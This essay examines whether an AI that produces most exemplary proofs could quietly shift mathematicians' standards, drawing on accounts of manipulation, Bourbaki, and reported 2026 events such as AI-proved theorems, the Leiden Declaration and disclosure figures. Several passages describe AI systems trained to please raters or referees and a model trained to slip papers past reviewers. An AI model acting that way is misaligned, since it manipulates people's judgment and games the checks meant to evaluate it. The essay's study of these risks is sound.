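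Influence through good work can be manipulative even if practitioners assessed the work and found it good. But both of Gorin's cases involve a concealed plan that the audience would object to. Without the planned lie, the man would just be a good friend. An overseer therefore has reason to ask what good work is for, though the work isn't suspicious in itself. A company would resemble Gorin's candidate if it published excellent proofs for ten years to make its file format the standard, while planning all along to charge journals for the software that reads it.

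Klenk's own account builds on this idea. A manipulator wants to affect people in some way and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons to them. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, adds that manipulation doesn't require an intention, because a system can have the function of affecting people. YouTube's recommendation algorithm has the function of keeping people watching. It will offer an extremist video if that works, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it.

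The citation AI is manipulative on this account even if it is open about its aim and treats terseness as good. It writes tersely because terse papers get cited, and would have written vaguely if vague papers got cited more. The checker AI also ignores its readers' reasons, but affecting readers is not its function, so it doesn't manipulate them. That could change without anyone intending it if the developer trained the next version on mathematicians' ratings, because the AI would then acquire the function of pleasing raters.

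Klenk's account is very broad. It also counts a graduate student as manipulative if she writes tersely because hiring committees like it and would have written in any other way that got her a job. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. His account therefore covers cases that the other accounts leave out, but it doesn't settle which of them are wrong.

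| Account | Citation AI, which aims at the shift | Checker AI, which doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulates if it hides its aim and exploits a weakness | Doesn't manipulate |
| Bypassing or worsening reasoning (Hanna) | Manipulates if exposure does the work and readers judge less well | Doesn't manipulate |
| Faulty attitudes (Noggle) | Manipulates if it treats the new taste as a mistake | Doesn't manipulate |
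| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulates if it picks its style only for the effect | Doesn't manipulate, unless training gives it the function of pleasing readers |

A defender of the citation AI might say that any large body of proofs will shape taste somehow, so the AI may as well shape it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. This doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The aim makes a moral difference, but the rival would still have been late for his interview if Jones had knocked him out by accident. Likewise, the checker AI moves mathematicians' standards just as far as the citation AI does.

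### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, focuses on the person whose values change. She asks whether the change happened in an acceptable way and sets aside whether the new values are good. Her examples are three people who end up with the same taste.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and eventually loves jazz as much as the friend who took him does. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing Finley a stream of jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

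Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far each person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can make people watch compulsively.

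She offers this rule as a starting point and accepts that it has a drawback. The rule would forbid anyone to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each person. That drawback seems acceptable, because the rule also forbids buttons that would change people in worse ways.

A mathematician who hears that the AI's proofs are worth learning from and spends a summer studying them resembles Daniel. A student whose reading list happens to be mostly the AI's papers is closer to Finley, though few people read proofs compulsively. Nobody in the thought experiment resembles Elsa.

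One could also ask people in advance which kinds of change they would accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, about how those preferences form. A mathematician might welcome a taste for terse proofs if she acquired it by arguing with colleagues, but resent it if she acquired it because a company found correctness easy to reward.

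Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people cannot tell welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones by studying causes alone. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would welcome a system that changed this taste. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers.

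They also see a way around this safeguard. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a system could deliberately change the meta-preferences too, and then satisfy them. Mathematicians would therefore benefit from writing theirs down early. Even then, they could consent only for themselves, and most of the people who will work under the new standards haven't started their degrees.

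### When individuals can turn back but the community can't

Ammann's criterion can be met for every individual mathematician but not for the field as a whole. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, and only 50 still write explanatory papers. Each of the others would do so too if at least 300 people already did, because there would then be enough sympathetic referees. Nobody prevents them from switching, but none of them do because too few others write this way. Any member can change her style on her own if she accepts the damage to her career, but the field can change only if a few hundred people switch together.

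It is harder still if there is no other source of exemplary work. Daniel could always have gone back to the music he liked before. A student who tires of terse proofs can read the classics, but they won't help her much if her subject is ten years old and only the AI has written about it.

MacIntyre thought that a community needs rival texts to settle its disagreements. Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, quotes his claim that some languages, such as the Greek of classical Athens, have enough canonical texts to support "alternative and rival modes of justification", but few enough to keep debates focused. MacIntyre expected these debates to reach a decision eventually. Corfield applies the idea to an imaginary Chinese mathematician in 1600 who has mastered the ancient *Nine Chapters* and then learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. He would struggle to decide which conception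 of mathematics was superior, but he would know that there was a decision to make. A student who has seen only one kind of excellent work might not realize that there is anything to decide.

### Excellence as a filter

Some philosophers think a healthy practice can protect itself. In an essay in The Gradient, Grietzer compares scientists who promote their views only by submitting research with scientists who also use propaganda, fraud and bribery. When scientists rely only on research, no single scientist's plan decides where science goes. The practice keeps the attempts that help it flourish, in a process somewhat like natural selection. On this view, even the citation AI is fairly safe as long as it can influence mathematicians only by attempting excellent work.

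But natural selection needs variation. If one AI supplies 90% of the candidates, mathematicians mostly choose among its proofs, guided by a taste that its earlier proofs helped to form. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves too. A taste for terseness leads people to write, teach and reward terse proofs, so it would spread whether or not it was good for mathematics.

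His essay suggests a better test than whether a style spreads. He relies on Tao's observation that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. An overseer could therefore ask what the terse proofs have led to. The filter is probably working if people have used them to find new concepts and connect distant fields, but it has probably let something through if they have led mainly to more terse proofs.

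### Explaining the old standard's failures

MacIntyre proposed a more demanding test in 1977. Someone whose beliefs break down resolves the crisis by finding a new account that explains both why the old beliefs made sense to her and how they misled her. MacIntyre used this idea against Thomas Kuhn's view that rival scientific paradigms are completely incommensurable. If supporters of one paradigm can explain the other's failures in terms its supporters accept, people can move between the paradigms for good reasons.

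In 1821, for example, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. A few years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions. In the 1840s other mathematicians found the condition that Cauchy's argument needed, now called uniform convergence. The exceptions don't meet this condition, but many familiar series do, which explains why the argument had looked right. The stricter standard came with a reason that Cauchy, one of the greatest practitioners of the old standard, could accept, and he published a corrected version of his theorem in 1853.

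The AI mathematician's defenders could similarly argue for checkable proofs by saying that a persuasive story tempts referees to skip steps, which explains both why mathematicians trusted the old papers and why some of those papers contained mistakes. The view that explanation is padding is harder to defend. Its defenders might say that mathematicians valued explanation only because it helped them catch errors, which machines now do better. An old-school mathematician would answer that explanation also gave her ideas for her next theorem, a benefit their account leaves out.

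This test is fairer to new standards than a rule that keeps only what both sides already favor, because it lets a new standard win over people who at first resisted it. But it needs people who understand both standards, and it begins with a crisis. Abel could show Cauchy an exception, but nobody can produce a counterexample to a taste for explanation. That taste may just have fewer adherents each year, so a slow drift might never cause the crisis that would lead anyone to apply the test.

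### Longino's conditions for criticism

Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), asked what a community needs if criticism is to correct its mistakes. She gave four conditions:

- The community has recognized places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members sometimes change their views in response.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
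- Its members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by differences in knowledge and ability.

A community can fail these conditions without silencing anyone. Journals might publish an essay against terse proofs, and referees might read it without changing how they judge papers. A critic who complains that a proof doesn't explain anything is appealing to a standard her readers no longer hold, and may sound old-fashioned to them. The AI may deserve more authority than any human on whether a proof is correct. That doesn't mean it deserves more authority on what proofs are for, but whoever produces most of the exemplary work gets that authority too.

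An overseer can check some of this without judging any proofs. She could count how often in the past ten years published criticism has led a journal to change its policy, and note who wrote the criticism. If it never has, the community has places to publish criticism but rarely acts on it.

### Supplying the work and training the judges

All these defenses, and the original reply that practitioners assess the AI's work and find it good, depend on judges who didn't learn their standards from the producer. After twenty years, the AI has shaped both the standards for judging its work and the training of the people who apply them.

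One might reply that this has happened in mathematics before. In the mid-1930s, a group of young French mathematicians began writing textbooks under the pseudonym Nicolas Bourbaki. They rebuilt much of mathematics from axioms, in a rigorous and very general style with hardly any pictures. Members of the group also held important university posts and taught many of the mathematicians who later judged others' work. For a generation, their style strongly influenced what mathematicians in France and elsewhere considered serious mathematics.

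Bourbaki meant to change standards, but few people would call this manipulation. The group explained its approach in an essay, *The Architecture of Mathematics*, and its members sincerely thought their style was better. They were open about their aim and gave reasons for it, so they would probably pass every test in the table. Aiming to change a community's standards is therefore not wrong in itself.

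Bourbaki's critics could also work in places where its style did not dominate. Arnold, who complained about the "mafia of left-brained mathematicians", had trained in Moscow, where a strong school worked in a different style. Benoit Mandelbrot, who thought in pictures, left France for IBM in 1958 and later said Bourbaki's influence was one reason. Geometry and concrete examples eventually regained much of their prestige. The precedent supports the view that a dominant producer can be innocent, but it also suggests that mathematics recovered partly because Bourbaki never dominated everywhere.

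### Whether an AI is different

An AI could produce far more than Bourbaki did, but a producer's influence depends more on its share of the work that others take as a model than on how many pages it writes. Euclid's *Elements*, a single work, dominated the teaching of geometry for about two thousand years.

The AI's speed may matter more. At 5,000 papers a year, it publishes about 14 a day. Critics can criticize the style in general without answering each paper. But mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. If an explanatory school needs three years to solve a problem and the AI needs a week, the school's solution will be the second proof of a known theorem. This takes away the school's chances to show what its style can do. Bourbaki's textbooks mostly reorganized known mathematics, so the open problems were still available to everyone.

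The most important difference between Bourbaki and AI is probably common origin. Bourbaki's members argued fiercely over drafts and had to leave the group at 50. A thousand copies of one AI share the same stylistic tendencies, and no age limit forces their replacement. A rival company's AI may share those tendencies too, if both companies reward proofs that a checker accepts. Mathematicians might then mistake ten producers' agreement about good style for ten independent opinions.

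In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen examines a similar problem with scientific claims that change what they describe, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. He thinks the power to do this can be legitimate even when it is great, provided the science is of equally high quality. He worries when power exceeds quality. This can happen through one very influential result, or through many similar results that dominate together, which he calls a "tyranny of the majority".

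His main example involves both. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP consistently had negative growth. Politicians used the finding to justify austerity, and several other groups of economists published results that seemed to confirm it. In 2013 the graduate student Thomas Herndon and his coauthors found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method.

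The AI's proofs contain no such errors and are excellent evidence for their theorems, so its power over which theorems people believe matches the quality of its work. But its terse style spreads along with the theorems, and the proofs provide very little evidence that terse proofs are better. By van Basshuysen's standard, the AI could have too much power over taste even if every proof it published were correct, and a graduate student who suspected this could not confirm it by checking the proofs for errors.

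An AI has one advantage over Bourbaki, because its developer can tell it to write in a different style. The developer could have it publish explanatory proofs as well, so that students could compare the two styles. But the same company would then supply both the dominant style and the alternative, and could withdraw the alternative whenever it became expensive.

### Innocent producers and lost control

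The distinction between persuasion and manipulation helps settle whom to blame. If the checker AI's developer wanted only correct proofs, none of the four accounts gives an overseer grounds to allege manipulation, so she would need another reason to restrict the AI's work.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation doesn't settle whether mathematicians still control their standards. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. The mathematicians may have the opposite problem, since nobody has manipulated them but they can't easily change their standards together. To find out, the overseer would have to study the community as well as the producer, asking whether students can still find excellent new work that the AI didn't write, whether criticism ever changes what referees want, and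 whether a field that preferred the old style could return to it.

Van Basshuysen holds scientists accountable for the quality of what they publish, but thinks responsibility for its power should be shared more widely in a democratic society. In mathematics, much of that responsibility would fall on journals, departments and funders. They could fund rival work and hire people who do it without first having to prove anyone guilty.

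## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of the argument

The AI mathematician in the thought experiment took twenty years to fill the canon. In 2026, real AI systems went from helping with proofs to solving famous problems within months. Mathematicians responded with declarations, an open letter and a new association, which is some evidence about whether practitioners notice pressure from AI companies on their standards.

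### How AI companies became major producers

According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, OpenAI announced at the start of August that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems. On September 8 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6 it released hundreds of AI-generated results at once.

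On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the formal proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community confirmed the proof by computer before people had time to understand it.

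A company can produce famous results without being a dominant producer. Students who began in the fall of 2026 still learned mostly from books that people had written.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Mathematicians began writing down their values before most of this happened. In September 2025 about sixty researchers met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 other participants then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on June 2.

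They list the values they want to preserve. A proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. Named authors should take credit and responsibility for results, and nobody should need proprietary equipment to follow an argument. Mathematicians should evaluate work by "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance" and set the direction of their own research.

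Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* summarizes five threats to these values. Four are unreliable results, missing attribution, dependence on expensive technology, and hype. The fifth, which is closest to the worry about slow influence, is that mathematicians may lose control of their own agenda if technical feasibility or commercial interests shape research. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which had more than 2,100 signatures by June 11, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026).

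In July Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that once AI can do a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, mathematicians have to think about their goals and values. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes his view that mathematicians should set the rules themselves and "not let external actors define those for us".

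Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people couldn't do it without new ideas. Colleagues then discussed and simplified the solution, sometimes for years, until it could go into a textbook. AI companies now treat the same problems as benchmarks and can announce a solution without any of that. The medalists call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground".

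Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that people's idea of understanding, and even of a valid proof, has always evolved. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, and later accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that mathematicians already routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so building on machine-checked proofs would just add to their tools.

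The history Nguyen describes gives good reason not to treat every change in standards as damage. But it doesn't show that this change is an improvement. To show that, he would have to explain what the old standard got wrong. The classification also supports his case less than he suggests. Specialists have spent decades writing a simpler second proof, partly because they worried that the people who understood the first would die without successors.

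Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who didn't sign, has a different objection. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means to understanding. He thinks it has been good to have people all along this spectrum, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He agrees that the field is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered patterns in the differences between powers that helped him when he met the topic later.

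If Gowers is right, one number can't describe the community's standard. Suppose half of mathematicians are at 0.1 on a scale from understanding to problem solving and half are at 0.7. If everyone then moves to the average, 0.4, a survey that reports only the average will show no change, although both original temperaments have disappeared.

Boaz Barak's *Math after AI*, in Windows on Theory, goes further back, to the sixteenth century, when Italian mathematicians kept their formulas secret because they won jobs in equation-solving duels. People remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi for organizing known results as much as for discovering new ones. Barak thinks mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to show that a result is new and interesting. He also expects people to keep up with AI's discoveries, because they have always handled complexity by inventing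 better abstractions. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, for example, and AI could similarly compress its own findings.

That would address the medalists' worry about proofs nobody understands. But an AI that did the compressing would choose the concepts and, in effect, write the next generation of textbooks. Its maker would then be a dominant producer of the mathematics that forms students' taste.

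M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medalists about understanding but blames mathematicians' own institutions. Departments counted papers and citations long before AI could write papers. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His point also matters for attribution, because an investigator who finds in 2040 that hiring committees prefer output to understanding would need to know how strongly they already had this preference in 2025.

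### Fast, traceable and opposed

The visible change met none of the argument's three conditions. It was fast enough for people to compare one month with the next. The companies announced their results under their own names, so nobody had to trace the source. Practitioners also protested, and Proofs and Prompts reports that the medalists' declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by September 16.

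Some people publicly changed their minds. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao later wrote about "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings. In the week of the declaration, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics.

In one case, protest changed what a group of mathematicians planned to reward. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the Caltech Mathathon, which students planned in August as a 40-hour contest to solve open problems with AI. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting a much smaller counteroffer, and got the full amount. OpenAI promised to match it. Several thousand people then signed an open letter against the event.

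Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the organizers and their critics talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. By late September both sides had agreed to this plan, and neither company was still a sponsor. One of the organizers began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal. Less than two months after the students announced the contest, its aim had changed from rewarding solutions to rewarding explanation.

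Communities can see when someone is moving their standards, as mathematicians did in 2026. They argued about the change and sometimes reversed it. The argument is only that the usual checks miss a change when it is slow, diffuse and endorsed by practitioners. The events of 2026 are consistent with that claim but hardly test it, because the checks worked in a case where the argument gave no reason to expect them to fail.

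Most of the protesters also objected to what the companies valued. They complained about rushed announcements, missing credit and threats to students' careers. Hardly anyone reported that their own idea of a good proof had changed. According to the argument, people will miss this kind of change.

### What students learn and referees reward

Tao's congress lecture helps explain why a change in taste would take longer. He divided problem solving into stages. Someone finds and verifies a proof, and people then evaluate and explain it. If others value and use the result, it may eventually reach the textbooks, a stage he called canonicalization. AI is already good at finding and verifying proofs, but its results from 2026 have had little time to reach textbooks, so any effect on students' taste has barely begun.

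AI may influence what people study before it influences how they write. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists, including mathematicians, sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea themselves. Judgments about which problems matter belong to what Corry calls the images of mathematics, and a scientist who follows a suggestion may not mention it in her paper. The study, which OpenAI ran on users of its own academic plan, doesn't show how often scientists took the advice.

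Referees are already responding to AI-written papers. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. He judged at least 12 of his 42 papers to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI, and found half of those hard to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

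One group admitted that they had never read the paper they submitted. They were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model. The model would then acquire the function of pleasing referees, which on Klenk's account could make it manipulative. If referees reward polished openings, the model will learn to write them, and referees who see many polished openings may come to expect them.

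Journals and hiring committees may change their standards in different ways. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging on his editorial boards that journals should judge the mathematics regardless of how much AI contributed. Hiring committees, which have long treated publication in a good journal as a sign of ability, would then need another sign. Baker expects good teaching and exposition to gain value. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations.

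In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes crediting a paper only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. Under this rule, AI companies would change the standard every time they released a better model. Referees could apply the same written rule in 2027 and 2037 and reward quite different work, and an overseer who compared only the wording would miss the change.

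The companies also help pay for discussions about standards. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics, launched a $15 million effort in October with money, tools and computing power from Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the effort pays for workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Unlike the CIA's support for *Encounter*, this funding is public, so critics can watch for its effects from the start.

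### What the survey and the disclosure figures measure

Two sets of figures from 2026 might seem to show standards changing. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October. They had planned a small survey of their department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen.

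DeepTech reports that over three quarters said the speed of AI progress was sapping their motivation. Among those who used AI in their research, more than half didn't like using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

The respondents weren't a random sample, and worried people were probably more likely to answer the survey and pass it on. A random sample would give the 70% a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, but that doesn't account for this bias. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of October 6, so the survey missed the reaction to that release and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

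The figures cover careers, motivation and the use of tools, but none of them measures what young mathematicians consider a good proof. They suggest two ways taste could change later. The people who care most about understanding may leave mathematics early, as Lee Sedol left Go. And people who use AI reluctantly may still teach their students to use it, and the students may not share their reluctance.

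The disclosure figures are more dramatic. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, measured a sixfold rise in four months. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read one week of new preprints in two fields by hand and found a higher share. By late November, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* in Quanta Magazine put the figure at about half of new papers.

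| Date (2026) | Papers counted | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | 4% |
| August | Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | 25% |
| September 14–18 | 152 preprints in two fields (De Bie) | 40% for any purpose, 35% for the mathematics |
| Late November | New mathematics papers (Quanta Magazine) | About half |

The share of papers that disclose AI use equals the share that use AI times the fraction of those that disclose it. If half of all papers used AI throughout, a rise in that fraction from 8% to 50% would take the disclosed share from 4% to 25%. Use has surely grown too, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from more use and how much from more disclosure. De Bie's count may also have raised later counts, because he emailed the authors to ask for a statement and several promised to add one. Springer told the editors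 of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year, which would raise the disclosed share even if nobody used AI more.

A disclosure also doesn't show how AI affected the paper. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A mathematician might have used AI to check a lemma in a long explanatory paper, or to write a terse one that she barely understood, and both papers would count the same. The figures do document one new standard, that mathematicians increasingly expect a paper to say whether its authors used AI, but they don't show whether mathematicians now want more explanation or less.

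### Shifts that nobody noticed

People can only point to the changes they noticed, so their examples can't show how many they missed. Mathematicians noticed the changes of 2026, but this doesn't mean they would notice others.

Suppose mathematicians notice 90% of fast shifts in their standards and 5% of slow ones. Over a century they notice nine fast shifts and one slow one, and conclude that slow shifts are rare. At those rates, the best estimate is ten fast shifts and twenty slow ones. If they instead notice half of all slow shifts, the best estimate is two slow ones. The list of noticed shifts is the same in both cases, so it can't show which estimate is right.

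A method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake could also estimate how many changes in standards go unnoticed. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The number in the lake is roughly the first catch times the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times. Suppose mathematicians complained about ten changes in their standards, and a historian working from old syllabi and referee reports found eight, including two the mathematicians had complained about. The estimate would be 10 × 8 / 2 = 40 changes, with 24 on neither list. This works only if the two searches are independent. If complaints and archives both tend to miss slow changes, the true number is higher than the estimate.

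One author who replied to De Bie compared AI's influence with what happened to the Italian school of algebraic geometry in the early twentieth century. Its leading members made deep discoveries about algebraic surfaces, but some came to trust their geometric intuition more than complete proofs, and several of their later results were wrong. Oscar Zariski and others then rebuilt the subject on firmer algebraic foundations. Historians know about this drift partly because it produced false theorems. A drift toward terse but correct proofs would produce none, so later mathematicians would have less reason to look for it.

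### Records to keep now

There is already some evidence of what mathematicians valued in 2026. In October Tao announced a public repository where specialists can annotate and revise OpenAI's proofs. Torres describes the repository as a response to incomplete citations and unclear arguments. Each revision records something a mathematician in 2026 thought a proof lacked. In 2036 someone could give the original versions to a new group and count how often they ask for the same explanations. The later group should also be volunteers, because people who enjoy repairing unclear proofs may value clarity more than most mathematicians do.

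The revised Mathathon could give even better material to panels that judge the same proofs every few years, because each new proof comes with an older proof of the same theorem. The panels could record which proof they prefer and why.

Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invited mathematicians to answer questions about AI publicly and in their own words. He also asked about their position in the profession and the economy, so that readers could see how circumstances affect opinions. He didn't intend the questionnaire as a rigorous survey, and respondents selected themselves. But anyone could ask the same people the same questions in ten years. Adding a few questions about specific proofs would make the answers more useful. A follow-up should include people who have left mathematics, or it would miss any change caused by their leaving.

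Martin's *AI use in arXiv mathematics papers* tracks disclosed and apparent AI use month by month from August 2025. It scores each preprint from 0 to 21 on markers of AI-style writing, whether or not the preprint mentions AI. This helps separate growing use from growing honesty about it, though people who pick up an AI's phrasing will also raise the scores. Martin should keep the original scoring program, even if he later writes a better one, so that someone can run it on new papers.

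Departments could archive their reading lists, exam syllabi and hiring criteria every year. If some adopt Etingof and Gerovitch's proposals earlier than others, investigators could compare what their students value before and after adoption, much as Ash, Chen and Naidu did with judges.

Only AI companies can record which problems their models most often suggest to mathematicians and how often the conversation goes on to develop one of them. Liao and colleagues could study what scientists ask for because OpenAI holds the conversations. OpenAI could use the same conversations to publish these figures each year. A mathematical society could then check whether the suggested problems became fashionable soon afterward, but it would have to rely on the company's own count unless it persuaded the company to let outside researchers check the data.
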